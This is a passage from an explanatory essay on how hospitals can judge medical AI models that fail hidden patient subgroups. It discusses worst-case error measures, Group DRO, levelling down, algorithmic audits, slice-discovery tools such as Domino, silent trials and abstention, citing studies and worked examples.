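If the hospital accepts an error rate of up to 5%, α\* is 9.75% in the example. Li and colleagues call α\* a certificate of robustness, because the error rate stays within the limit in every describable subpopulation larger than α\*. A smaller α\* is better. A certificate of 9.75% gives no assurance about smaller groups, and it would be the same whether the model was wrong for 40% of a tiny group or about 5% of a much larger one. Calculating W at several values of α, as in the table, distinguishes these cases.

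W depends on which attributes *Z* includes. If the hospital records only sex, W is 1.39% at every α and does not reveal the errors among the old machine's patients. If it records the department but not the machine, and the old machine shares a department with newer ones that scan 9,000 other patients, W at α = 1% is 4.9% instead of 40%. The hospital does not have to name the group, but it must have recorded something that distinguishes it.

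Putting everything into *Z*, including the right answer, does not get around this, because W then contains no information beyond the average error rate. Li and colleagues describe this choice of *Z* as the most conservative. Each misdiagnosed patient has a μ of 1 and everyone else a μ of 0, so the calculation just ranks individual errors. At α = 1%, the worst-served 1,000 patients all come from the 1,390 whom the model got wrong, and W is 100%. It would also be 100% for the doctors, and for any model with an overall error rate of 1% or more, however evenly its errors were spread. At α = 10%, W is 13.9%, exactly ten times the overall error rate.

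A workable minimum standard must define groups by features that people can observe without knowing whether the model was right. This requirement answers a common worry about such standards, that with hindsight one can always find some group that a model failed completely.

A hospital can't observe μ directly, because for each patient it sees only a right or a wrong diagnosis. Li and colleagues use part of the test data to train a second model to predict the first model's loss from *Z*. They then calculate W on the rest of the data and correct for the second model's mistakes. A smaller α requires more data. If the second model fails to learn where the first goes wrong, the estimate of W will probably be too optimistic.

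One study compared four kinds of model for predicting warfarin doses, using data from 4,788 patients. The right dose can differ tenfold between patients, and a wrong one can cause serious side effects. The models predicted the dose about equally well on average. A hospital that compared only these averages would have missed that all four did much worse for the worst-served 5% of patients, where the loss was as much as six times the average.

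A second test, on satellite photographs, checked whether the measure predicts later failures. Four models classified land use in pictures taken up to 2013 with about 60% accuracy. The model with the best worst-case results on those pictures was right 56% of the time on pictures from 2016 to 2018, compared with 51% for the model with the lowest average loss. Measuring the worst case helped the researchers pick the better model, though this is a single comparison of four models. None of the four did well everywhere, and even the better model was right on only 38% of pictures from Africa.

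### Results on patient records

A minimum standard would be easy to meet if training against the worst group reliably worked, but the largest test on patient records was disappointing. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance* (2021), Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues used records from three American databases, the largest with 212,140 patients, to predict deaths in hospital, long stays and readmissions. They grouped patients by age, by sex, and by race and ethnicity. They compared ordinary training on all the data with five versions of Group DRO, separate models for each group, balanced sampling, and choosing whichever model had the best worst-group result. With few exceptions, none of these alternatives beat ordinary training, either overall or in the worst group. When they trained against the worst age group, several versions of Group DRO made the predictions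 worse, especially for younger patients.

The results probably differ from those on Waterbirds because the models fail for different reasons. The Waterbirds training pictures contain everything a network needs to learn to rely on the bird instead of the background. Patient records may not contain enough information to predict who will die, and giving a group extra weight can't add that information.

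Pfohl and colleagues also found that loss was a poor guide to which group needed help. A group's loss depended mostly on the share of its members who died. About 4% of patients aged 75 to 90 died in hospital, against 0.7% of those aged 18 to 30. Yet the model ranked patients by risk equally poorly in both groups, with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.89 for patients aged 30 to 45. A method that prioritizes the group with the highest loss would tend to concentrate on the oldest patients and overlook the youngest.

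In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) address this by subtracting from each group's loss an estimate of the lowest loss that any model of the same type could achieve for that group. They then train the model to reduce the largest remainder, called the *excess loss*. Suppose patients with a scan have a loss of 0.20, which a better model could cut to 0.10, and patients without one have a loss of 0.40, which no model could bring below 0.39. Group DRO would focus on the patients without a scan, although their loss could fall by at most 0.01, while training on excess loss would focus on the patients with one. On three medical datasets, the whole method, which also lets groups with different tests learn from one another, lowered worst-group loss by up to 79%. The gains appeared when groups differed in how predictable they were,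 or when a group's own data could not support a good model.

Excess loss is a sensible target for training but a bad test for deployment, because a model could have no excess loss in a group and still misdiagnose 40% of it. The patients would care about that 40%, and about whether a doctor would do better. In the 100,000-patient example, the doctors' results show that a much lower error rate is possible, at least with the information doctors have.

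Other recent results are mixed. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) reports that well-tuned ordinary training matched or beat methods designed for fairness, and that no single method won on every dataset. But artificially varying the training images helped groups on which models did poorly, without lowering accuracy. Gourabathina and colleagues had more success with a method that needs no group labels. They take an ordinarily trained model and find the cases where it gave the right answer a low probability. They then find a few directions in the model's internal representation along which those cases vary most, and adjust the final layer only in those directions.

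This adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 72.1% to 78.2% on records of intensive-care patients, and average accuracy rose slightly too. On a registry of heart patients, the gain was within the margin of error. On the chest X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose from 41.7% to 75.3%, but average accuracy fell from 88.6% to 79.6%, so the overall error rate nearly doubled. A simpler method that only rebalances the classes reached a worst-group accuracy of 74.6%, which suggests that most of the gain came from paying more attention to the rarer diagnosis. The adjustment can't add information that the original model never extracted from the image, and it works only if the failures show up in the data that researchers use to make it.

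A method meant to protect the weakest group can make a model perform much worse in that group. On the heart registry, when researchers knew only the patients' ages, ordinary training reached 91.1% in the worst group, while resampling the data to balance the classes reached only 35.4%. A hospital therefore has to measure how the model performs in the weakest group, and shouldn't assume that the developer has protected that group just by using such a method.

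Pfohl and colleagues conclude that developers who want better results for a group may need data from more of its patients, or new measurements that make the outcome easier to predict. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) derive how to divide a data budget between two groups that must share one model. If the groups are very different and the distribution of their features is unknown in advance, developers should collect similar numbers from each, even when they care more about one of them. With too little data, errors can shift from one group to the other while the weighted total hardly changes, so a developer trying to protect a small group could end up increasing its errors.

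### Fixing the acceptable gap in advance

Health systems can test the finished model instead of relying on the training method, and refuse it if it performs too badly for any group. *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II* (Patil, Karabacak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that health systems decide before testing how large a difference in errors or harmful omissions they will accept between the best-served and worst-served groups. If any group fell outside the limit, the health system would have to fix the problem or delay deployment. The groups would include race, sex, age, disability, pregnancy, language, literacy and insurance status.

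The timing matters because a hospital that has already bought a system has a strong incentive to decide that the gap it found is acceptable. Patil and colleagues do not say how large a gap is acceptable, but they want stricter limits for systems that recommend treatment than for those that handle paperwork. They suggest that hospitals pool their data when a group is too small for one hospital to test alone. They also acknowledge that the places with the fewest doctors, which might benefit most from these systems, are often the least able to pay for such testing.

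The proposal depends on a list of groups, so, like Group DRO, it can miss errors in groups that aren't listed. A limit on the gap between groups can also block a model that makes fewer errors in every group. Suppose doctors misdiagnose 9% of one group and 10% of another, while a model misdiagnoses 1% and 6%. The gap would grow from one percentage point to five, so a hospital with a three-point limit would have to delay the model.

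### Levelling down

A worse problem with limits on the gap is that a developer can meet them by making the model less accurate. A model that misdiagnosed 40% of the hidden group and 35% of everyone else would satisfy a five-point limit while making 35,050 errors. Philosophers call this *levelling down*, which means achieving equality by making the better-off worse off while helping nobody.

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) shows that common fairness software can automatically close a gap between groups by making one group worse off without helping the other. In the paper's example, a system that predicts lung cancer misses more future cases among Black patients than among white patients. The developers can first relabel some borderline Black patients from low risk to high risk, which catches more cancers but causes more false alarms. At some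 point the false alarms become unacceptable, and the software can close the remaining gap by relabelling some white patients from high risk to low risk. This leaves more white patients with undiagnosed cancer and helps no Black patient.

This happens because the software looks for the most accurate model that treats the groups equally. Changing a prediction reduces accuracy least where the model's confidence is lowest, and both groups contain such cases. The software therefore loses the least accuracy by improving results slightly for one group and worsening them slightly for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the standard examples for two popular fairness toolkits, and in both, the better-served group ended up worse off. Developers often miss this because they report only the gap between groups, not the rate for each. *OxEnsemble* (2025), a paper on medical imaging, cites a finding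 by Zhang and colleagues that methods for equalizing performance made it worse in every group.

Supporters of a minimum standard can reply that it doesn't require equal performance across groups. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend minimum rate constraints, under which a model must, for example, catch at least 90% of cancers in every group. This requirement creates no incentive to make the model worse for white patients, because doing so would not help meet it. When the researchers tested this approach on census data by gradually raising the minimum rate of positive decisions, the rate for women rose until it matched the rate for men, and then both rose together.

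For the same degree of equality, a minimum standard usually reduces overall accuracy more than levelling down does, because the software must change predictions the model was more confident about. In screening, that means more false alarms, and Mittelstadt and colleagues say health systems should pay to follow them up. They also adjust the threshold for each group separately, which is impossible when nobody can tell who belongs to the group. For a hidden group, a hospital could only lower the threshold for all patients and accept more false alarms among all of them.

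A minimum standard can also be too strict. If doctors misdiagnose 60% of some group and a model misdiagnoses 40%, a 10% cap on misdiagnoses would deny the model to the people it helps most. A better rule would compare each group's results with the care it gets now, and the model in the 100,000-patient example would still fail that test.

But refusing that model is also a kind of levelling down. It protects the 1,000 patients in the hidden group but denies the other 99,000 a large benefit. A hospital that can't tell which patients are in the group has to use either the model or the doctors for everyone.

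Mittelstadt and colleagues allow levelling down in some cases but not others, as two American examples illustrate. When ordered to desegregate its swimming pools, the city of Jackson, Mississippi, closed all of them, which gained Black residents nothing and kept the races apart. Benton County, Oregon, temporarily stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state resolved whether same-sex couples could marry, with the aim of extending the right to more people. They argue that developers may similarly hold back a model that serves a disadvantaged group badly in order to force its improvement.

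By this reasoning, a delay is justifiable if it leads to a repair. When the model fails a listed group, the hospital can tell the developer what to fix and check whether the new version meets the standard. It can do neither for a hidden group, because it doesn't know whom the model is failing, so a delay helps only if someone uses the time to look for the group.

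## The case for searching for hidden groups before release

A model that detects hip fractures shows what a search can add to an excellent test result. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, compared it with doctors on 400 X-rays from the emergency department of the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia, half of them showing a fracture. The model's AUC was 0.994, against 0.969 for five radiologists, and none of the 13 doctors in the study matched its sensitivity of 95.5% or its specificity of 99.5%. (The radiologists' AUC rises to 0.985 if "likely fracture, needs further imaging" counts as finding a fracture.)

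The researchers then tried the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California, where its sensitivity fell to 75.0%. It still ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.980, but many fractures now scored below the threshold chosen in Adelaide. To catch more than 95% of fractures again, the researchers had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001, which cut specificity from 100% to 87.8%. An ordinary test at a second hospital is enough to reveal this kind of failure, because the failure shows up in average performance.

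Six of the 400 Adelaide X-rays showed abnormal bones or joints, and the model got three of those six wrong, an error rate of 50% compared with 2.5% overall.

### How the audit worked

The team found this weakness through an *algorithmic audit*, in which experts in the field lead a structured search for a model's worst mistakes and the cases where they occur. *The medical algorithmic audit*, a companion paper by Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), sets out the method. Auditors define what the model is for and what harm it could do. They list the ways it could fail at each step of a patient's care, rank those risks, collect the documents and data they need, test the model, and decide what to do about the results.

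In the hip-fracture audit, the team scored each possible failure from 1 to 4 for severity and for frequency. They left out the method's optional third score, for how easily staff would notice a failure, because most of the failures would be hard to notice and so would have scored much the same.

The team first tested the model on groups chosen in advance. Some were based on age and sex, and others on the type of fracture, which a radiologist had defined by its location and how far the bone had shifted. The team found nothing alarming. The model's AUC was at least 0.96 in all 15 groups and higher than the radiologists' in 14 of them. The exception was a set of nine subtle fractures, where the model scored 0.964 and the radiologists 0.982.

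A radiologist then reviewed all ten of the model's errors and noticed that abnormal bones and joints appeared suspiciously often. The team went back through the 400 images and labelled every such case, including those the model had diagnosed correctly. The six patients had either Paget's disease, which disrupts the internal structure of bone, or a badly deformed hip joint. Neither condition was among the 15 groups.

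The model had also missed a fracture that was obvious to a human because the broken bone was clearly out of place. This error wasn't visible in the earlier results, where the AUC was 1.000 for both moderately and severely displaced fractures. Heat maps of the image areas that influenced the model suggested that it relied on a smooth curve along the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck. The displaced pieces may have formed a curve that looked intact, although the researchers say that a single error can't establish this.

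Oakden-Rayner said in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* that "these findings, and risks, were only detected via audit." The article also reports that the professional college for radiologists in Australia and New Zealand was adding audits to its practice standards.

Three errors in only six cases are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from about 12% to 88%, and the main paper doesn't report how often radiologists were wrong about the same patients. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues reply that an audit is meant to discover possible dangers, which a larger sample can then confirm or rule out.

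The researchers planned a randomized trial in a working hospital as their next step, and did not conclude that hospitals should reject the model. The audit should make that trial more informative, because they now know to record abnormal bones.

### Three ways to search

The 2020 paper on hidden stratification by Oakden-Rayner and colleagues describes three techniques, and the hip-fracture audit used two of them. In *schema completion*, an expert lists in advance the clinically distinct kinds of case that a broad diagnosis covers, and labels them in the test data. The much larger training set needs no new labels. Professional bodies could agree on such lists, which would let buyers compare products.

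This technique had already shown that the same hip-fracture model was worse at detecting subtle fractures. But it checks only the groups that someone thought of, and labelling every subtype would take impossibly long. New treatments and new diseases can also make a list of groups out of date. Manufacturers often fail to report results even for the most obvious groups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review of AI devices approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), in which fewer than 19% reported on age groups and fewer than 4% gave any information on race or ethnicity.

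*Error auditing*, which means reviewing a model's mistakes by eye, revealed both the abnormal bones and the collapsed lungs without chest drains. The reviewer doesn't need a list of possible groups and spends time only on the model's errors. However, the method depends on one person noticing a pattern, and a rare group produces few errors. The Adelaide radiologist had three errors out of ten that suggested a pattern. With half as many test images, there would probably have been one or two, which might have looked like chance.

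The third technique is *clustering*, in which software groups similar cases and a person examines the clusters with the most errors. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a simple version on the collapsed-lung images. They used the model's internal description of each X-ray to sort the images into between two and five clusters, then compared clusters with high and low error rates. Chest drains appeared in 17% of the high-error cluster and 84% of the low-error one, so a radiologist comparing the two would have had a good chance of spotting the difference.

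The same procedure failed on the bone and joint X-rays. Degenerative joint disease, which the model often missed, made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one. Clustering can separate a group only if the descriptions given to the software distinguish its members from other images. Images that the model failed to tell apart may have similar descriptions.

### How Domino forms its groups

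Researchers have since developed many clustering methods for this task, which they call *subgroup discovery* or *slice discovery*. One of the most widely used is Domino (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which is designed to find groups that have a high error rate and share a feature that a person can describe. It works in three steps.

The first step turns each image into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar images close together. Domino takes its embeddings from a separate model trained on images paired with text, such as photographs with captions or X-rays with radiologists' reports. This helps when the model under test has never learned the distinction that defines a hidden group. It also means that auditors need only the tested model's predictions, not access to its internal workings.

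The second step sorts the cases with a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of several overlapping groups. Each group *j* has a size, a typical region of the embedding space, a typical mix of right answers and a typical mix of predictions. The software looks for the groups that maximize

sum over cases *i* of log { sum over groups *j* of P(*j*) × P(*zᵢ* | *j*) × [P(*yᵢ* | *j*) × P(*ŷᵢ* | *j*)]^γ }

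*zᵢ* is the embedding of case *i*, *yᵢ* is the correct answer, and *ŷᵢ* is the model's prediction. P(*j*) is the share of cases in group *j*, and the other terms are the probabilities of seeing that embedding, answer and prediction in that group. The software starts with provisional groups, calculates each case's chance of belonging to each group, and uses those chances to re-estimate the groups. It repeats the last two steps until the estimates barely change.

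The exponent γ controls how much the model's errors count when assigning an X-ray to a group. Suppose two groups are the same size and every patient in both has a collapsed lung. The model misses 5% of the collapsed lungs in group A and 60% in group B. A new X-ray looks three times as typical of A as of B, but the model has called it healthy. If γ is 0, only appearance counts, and the odds are 3 to 1 that the X-ray belongs to A. If γ is 1, the missed diagnosis also counts, and because it is 12 times as likely in B, the odds become 4 to 1 in favour of B. If γ is 2, the 12 is squared, and the odds in favour of B rise to 48 to 1.

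A higher γ makes the software group the model's mistakes together more strongly, even when they look less alike. Without γ, the software might find many neat groups that have nothing to do with errors.

In the third step, Domino averages the embeddings in each group, subtracts the average for the group's most common class, and searches a long list of phrases for the one that best matches the result. It might label a group of errors "snow", for example.

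To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 problems with known answers. They hid the detailed labels in existing data and used real or simulated models that failed on one of the labelled groups. That group was rare, badly labelled, or affected by a misleading correlation. Domino found the right group in 36% of the problems, while earlier methods found it in no more than 23%. When the failure came from a misleading correlation, as it did with chest drains, Domino did worse on everyday pictures than simply sorting the cases by right answer and prediction.

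### What clustering found in medical images

In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025), Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tried a simplified version of Domino on two medical models. They left the correct diagnoses out of the clustering so that a hospital could also use it on new patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

The researchers first tested the clustering method on a problem they had created. They added two kinds of mark to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and bright vertical lines, and trained a model that came to rely on both. They then acted as if only the lines had been recorded. Comparing patients with and without lines missed most of the gap in accuracy. The clustering method, which had no labels for either mark, found groups on which the model's accuracy matched its accuracy on the patients who were truly affected.

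On unaltered chest X-rays, a model for detecting enlarged hearts was right about 90% of the time in most of the discovered groups, but less than 60% of the time in a few. On photographs of skin lesions, the clustering found a group of 738 lesions, about 1% of the test set, in which the model classifying them was right only 5% of the time. Comparing patients by recorded details such as age and sex revealed neither failure. Comparing the skin lesions by colour and size did not reveal the second failure either, although those features had clearly influenced how the software grouped them.

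These numbers are less dramatic than they look. Only 17 of the 738 skin lesions were malignant, so a model that was wrong about 95% of the group must have raised a false alarm on at least 680 harmless ones. The group may be little more than lesions that the model flagged as cancer, which the clustering can easily put together because it uses the model's predictions.

Something similar seems to have happened in the follow-up study by Bissoto and colleagues (2026), which used the same chest X-ray collection. The worst of its 15 groups had an accuracy of 61%, a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 2%. The model reported an enlarged heart for nearly everyone in that group, whose defining feature was high scores. The model's overall results imply that roughly 58% of its reports of an enlarged heart are correct, so grouping all the patients with such reports would produce an equally bad group.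 The poor results are useful to know about, but they don't show that the patients in the worst group share a feature that causes the errors.

Other groups in the follow-up are harder to dismiss. Two of them had very similar records, with many tubes and other devices visible in both, yet the model caught 39% of enlarged hearts in one and 15% in the other. None of the more than 80 recorded details explained the difference, although the margin of error on the 39% figure was wide. Pacemakers were one of the distinguishing features of another group, where accuracy was 76%. Only 200 of the 22,281 test images had labels for pacemakers, so a conventional comparison could easily have overlooked them.

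Across all 15 groups, membership was most strongly linked to the angle of the X-ray and other details of how staff took it. Sex had only a mild influence, and just one ethnic category was linked to any group. A hospital that compared only demographic groups would have missed the stronger links to how the X-rays were taken.

### How often the groups are real

A cluster of images is of little use until someone can say what the images have in common. In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people can do this correctly. They trained a model to recognize objects in everyday images and showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 images from Domino, from another method called PlaneSpot, or from a random sample of the model's errors. For each set, the students wrote down what kind of image they thought the model failed on.

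*Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) introduces PlaneSpot, a simpler method than Domino. PlaneSpot reduces the model's internal representation of each image to two dimensions, adds the model's confidence as a third, clusters the resulting points, and ranks each cluster by its error rate multiplied by its number of errors.

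The students produced 180 hypotheses, and the researchers found enough other photographs fitting the description to check 136 of them. They counted a hypothesis as correct if the model was at least 20 percentage points less accurate on those photographs than on the object in general.

| Source of the pictures | Correct hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Domino | 73% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

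Only Domino's lead over random errors was statistically significant. The students found the sets from both methods easier to describe than random errors, and more of the pictures matched their descriptions. But a close match did not make a hypothesis more likely to be correct. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures matched the description, 60% of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses based on the two methods.

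Plumb and colleagues explain how this can happen. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of photographs of zebras with people. A method that looks for errors may return only the other 10%. The model is wrong about every picture in that set, so a reasonable observer concludes that it can't handle zebras with people. Domino can create this illusion because it tends to group mistakes together, which is also what makes it useful.

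People also disagreed about what they saw. Three students looked at each set, and their descriptions differed for 75% of the sets from Domino and PlaneSpot. For 30% of the sets, they gave three different answers. One set on which all three agreed was "broccoli on pizza". These were students looking at ordinary photographs. Radiologists may do better with X-rays, but the differences between X-rays are often much subtler.

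A developer who acts on a wrong hypothesis may spend months collecting the wrong images, and retraining on them may make the model worse for other groups. Developers can guard against this by checking each hypothesis on new cases, or at least on every case that fits the description. The Adelaide team took the second approach and relabelled all 400 images. If the team had counted only the errors, the model would have seemed to fail every patient with abnormal bones, when it had diagnosed half of them correctly.

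### Methods in 2026

Newer methods do better on planted problems. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) describe one in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*. It links each image to its nearest neighbours, then looks for a set of images with large errors and many links between them. On the benchmark that came with Domino, they checked the ten images that the method ranked as most typical of the group it had found. On average, 47% to 61% of these images belonged to the group with the known failure, depending on the type of failure, compared with 36% to 53% for Domino and 18% to 29% for PlaneSpot.

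*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga et al., 2026) reports better results with a different kind of model, the *concept bottleneck model*. Such a model first predicts features that people can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then bases its diagnosis only on those predictions, so people can trace its errors through those features. In cases the model got wrong, CB-SLICE changes one feature at a time to see which ones most affect the answer. It then clusters those cases by the model's predictions for the influential features and describes each cluster by the features that, if changed, would most readily move a case out of it.

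The table shows the share of the ten most typical images that belonged to the known failing group, for one of the two training procedures Konforti and colleagues tried. Domino usually came second.

| Test collection | Domino | CB-SLICE |
|---|---|---|
| Birds on land and water | 62% | 83% |
| Celebrity faces | 64% | 84% |
| Cats and dogs, indoors and outdoors | 86% | 91% |
| Sums of two handwritten digits | 41% | 100% |

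CB-SLICE also found a failure that nobody had planted. In the sums, the model regularly misread a 3 on the right-hand side as a 2. A developer could respond immediately by adding more examples of the digit.

However, CB-SLICE needs a list of features that includes whatever is causing the failure. In these tests, the list already included the feature behind each misleading correlation, such as the background of the bird pictures. In the collapsed-lung case, nobody had labelled chest drains, so CB-SLICE could have reported only combinations of other features. This is also the main weakness of labelling subtypes in advance, although CB-SLICE needs only the individual features and can find which combinations cause errors.

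Another approach is to describe possible failures in words and then check them. *GH-ESD* (2025) generates hypotheses about where an object detector fails and uses a model that handles both images and text to verify them against specific image regions. Its benchmark contains real failures labelled by experts, rather than planted ones. More tests of this kind would better show how well these methods work in practice.

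### What a find permits

Once auditors have identified a failing group, staff who can recognize its members can send them to doctors and use the model for everyone else. In the 100,000-patient example, this would reduce total errors from the model's 1,390 to 1,090, with 100 in the group and 990 among everyone else. That is fewer errors than the model or the doctors would make alone, and no patient in the group is worse off than before. Supporters of overall benefit and supporters of a minimum standard could both accept this arrangement.

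Patients with deformed hips may be a group of this kind, because a radiographer can notice the deformity while taking the X-ray. The hip-fracture team suggested excluding them if further monitoring confirmed the problem. But Liu and colleagues warn that excluding people could create a two-tier service in which some groups miss out on any benefit from the model.

If staff can't recognize the group in time, the developer may still be able to repair the model, usually by collecting more examples of the cases it gets wrong and retraining it. If no more examples are available, the developer can give the existing ones more weight or create artificial ones. Once auditors have found and labelled a group, the developer can also add it to the groups covered by Group DRO or a minimum standard. Bissoto and colleagues used the discovered groups as labels to reduce the bias those groups had exposed, though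 only as a proof of concept.

Hospitals can't usually alter a model they have bought, but they can warn its users, require a doctor to check its results, or stop using it. In the University of Birmingham's *AI in health*, Liu says staff could use an audit to "withdraw the AI technology completely if needed". Liu and colleagues add that sudden withdrawal can also harm patients, so a hospital should weigh that harm against the harm of continuing to use the model.

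These benefits have to justify the delay. In the example, they made up for a year's delay after a little over five years of use, so they would make up for a month's delay after a little over five months if the search succeeds. If the chance of success is only 36%, Domino's rate on its own benchmark, it would take about 15 months on average. A search lasting a few weeks is therefore easy to justify for a model that will be in service for years. The search needn't take a year, because the Adelaide radiologist had ten errors to review and the team had 400 images to relabel.

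### Why an empty search is weak evidence

A hospital learns much more from a search that finds a confirmed failure than from one that finds nothing. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model fails seriously on some group, and that a search would find such a group 36% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the search finds nothing, the chance that such a group exists falls only to 39%. A search that found 90% of such groups would lower it to 9%, but nobody has shown that any method finds unknown failures that reliably.

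The published success rates may be too optimistic, because researchers can score a method only on groups that already have labels. Yu and colleagues point out that this kind of test can miss patterns the labels don't capture. Labelled groups are also probably easier to find, because somebody has already recognized them as distinct. Plumb and colleagues avoided part of this problem by generating pictures of coloured squares and circles and training models to fail on chosen combinations, so that they knew every blind spot in advance. However, these pictures are much simpler than X-rays.

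Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give developers "a false sense of security". The risk is greater if regulators require a search for approval. A developer who wants to sell a model has little reason to search thoroughly, and a report that no hidden groups were found can look the same whether the search was careless or careful.

Auditors can't easily set a pass mark either. Liu and colleagues say that their risk scores are for deciding which dangers to examine first, not for setting a threshold for acceptable risk. They leave open who should carry out audits, because few people have both the medical and technical skills required.

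Regulators could test how well auditors search by giving the auditors a version of the model in which someone else has planted a failure, much as Bissoto and colleagues added marks to chest X-rays. If the auditors missed an obvious planted failure, it would not be reassuring that they found nothing in the real model. Finding the planted failure would not prove that they could find a real one, which might be harder to detect.

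Even a perfect search covers only the cases in the test data. If abnormal bones were as common at Stanford as in the Adelaide sample, the 81 X-rays from Stanford would have included about one case, too few to form a pattern. The researchers also excluded all patients with metal implants from both sets and had no data on race or ethnicity. The model can recognize implants and decline to assess those patients, which removes that risk. But if it fails on any other kind of patient missing from the test images, the first evidence will come from people whose X-rays it reads after release.

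## The case for limited release with monitoring

People who favour limited release expect some failures to escape every test and search, so they rely on safeguards during use and on withdrawing the model if it does harm. *Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) supports part of this view, concluding that certifying a system on past records cannot replace monitoring for errors after launch. But several of the usual safeguards work poorly when nobody knows which patients the model is failing.

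### Silent trials and small releases

In a silent trial, the model runs on new patients as they arrive, but the doctors treating them don't see its answers. Suppose the hospital in the 100,000-patient example sees those patients in a year and runs a silent trial for five weeks, which covers about 10,000 of them. If the model's mistakes and the doctors' mistakes are unrelated, the two will disagree about 425 patients. A panel that correctly settles each disagreement will find 132 errors by the model, 36 of them among the 100 patients in the hidden group. The hidden group's share of the errors is about the same as the share from abnormal bones in the hip-fracture audit, but the trial provides far more errors to compare.

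The model harms nobody during a silent trial, but the hospital gives up five weeks of its benefit, about 161 errors that the model would have prevented overall. The evidence is easy to collect because doctors are still diagnosing everyone. Once the model replaces them, nobody independently examines the patients it clears. The trial misses patients whom the model and the doctors both misdiagnose, and it doesn't show how doctors would respond to the model's advice.

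The next step is usually a release to a small number of patients or a single hospital. A release to 10,000 patients limits the model to 40 errors in the hidden group, where doctors would make 10, even if nobody knows the group exists. But if the model fails on scans from one old machine, a pilot at a hospital without that machine will not reveal the problem. *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?* (2026), an audit of predictions in intensive care, could not compare Hispanic and white patients because the Hispanic patients were concentrated in the equivalent of about four hospitals.

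A hospital can also restrict the model to decisions where a mistake is easy to correct. This protects an unidentified group of patients better than restricting the model to certain kinds of patient, because it limits the harm of each error regardless of which patient it affects.

### When abstention leaves the worst errors in place

Abstention often disappoints for unknown groups, though it seems well suited to them because the model declines individual cases and needs no list of groups. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain why in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They measure the model's confidence as ½ log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the probability it assigns to its own answer. Confidence is 0 when *p* is 50% and rises as *p* approaches 100%. The *margin* of a case is the confidence if the answer is right and the negative of the confidence if it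 is wrong.

With a confidence threshold of τ, the model gives a right answer when the margin is at least τ, gives a wrong one when the margin is −τ or lower, and abstains in between. If *F*(*t*) is the share of cases with a margin of *t* or less, the accuracy of the answers it still gives is

*A*(τ) = [1 − *F*(τ)] / [*F*(−τ) + 1 − *F*(τ)]

Raising the confidence threshold τ makes the model abstain on more cases, both right and wrong, starting with the least confident, so the wrong answers that remain are the confident ones. If a group has many of those, abstention may remove its right answers faster than its wrong ones. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric margin distributions, including the normal distribution, raising the threshold steadily improves accuracy in groups where it starts above 50% and steadily lowers it in groups where it starts below 50%.

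Suppose the margins in the 100,000-patient example follow normal curves with a standard deviation of 1, and the model abstains whenever its confidence is below 1, a threshold that corresponds to a probability of 88%. The last row shows a worse version of the hidden group.

| | Errors without abstention | Cases passed to doctors | Errors among cases the model still answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone else | 1% | 9% | 0.05% |
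| Hidden group | 40% | 67% | 32% |
| Hidden group, worse version | 60% | 67% | 68% |

In the original version, doctors receive two thirds of the hidden group, although nobody knows the group exists. If they misdiagnose their usual 10% of those patients, errors in the group fall from 400 to about 172. Abstention can greatly help an unknown group if the model's predictions for its members have low confidence. If the model made all 400 errors with high confidence, like calling a white dog a cat, abstention would prevent none of them.

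Even in the favourable version, the group benefits less than everyone else. Its error rate among answered cases falls by a fifth, while the rate for other patients falls twentyfold. Jones and colleagues compare abstention with an imaginary rule that withholds the same numbers of right and wrong answers, chosen without regard to group. Under that rule, the hidden group's error rate would be about 7% instead of 32%. For a group with 40 times everyone else's error rate to do as well under abstention as under this rule at every threshold, its density of borderline cases, those at a margin of zero, must also be at least 40 times as high. With these normal curves, it is only about 14 times as high.

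Jones and colleagues tested abstention on five image and text datasets, and average accuracy rose on all five. On celebrity photographs, however, accuracy in the worst group fell. On a task about pairs of sentences, withholding half of all answers raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. A model for detecting fluid around the lungs did worse than the imaginary rule in its worst group at every threshold. Abstention worked much better on models trained with Group DRO, which had similar margins in every group, but that training requires group labels, which hidden groups lack.

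More recent studies have not found a general remedy. In *The Margin Knows the Background*, Sahoo, Puhan and Mahanta (2026) compared ways to measure confidence in three models that match images with text. On the Waterbirds dataset, they set a single threshold so that each model answered about 80% of the pictures. When confidence was measured as the gap between the two highest class scores, the models answered 13 to 22 percentage points less often for the least-served group than on average. Using the top score alone reduced that shortfall to between 4 and 6 points but led to slightly more errors overall. On another collection of photographs, the same change raised the error rate in the worst group by 5 to 7 points. A developer would need to know the groups to choose the right measure.

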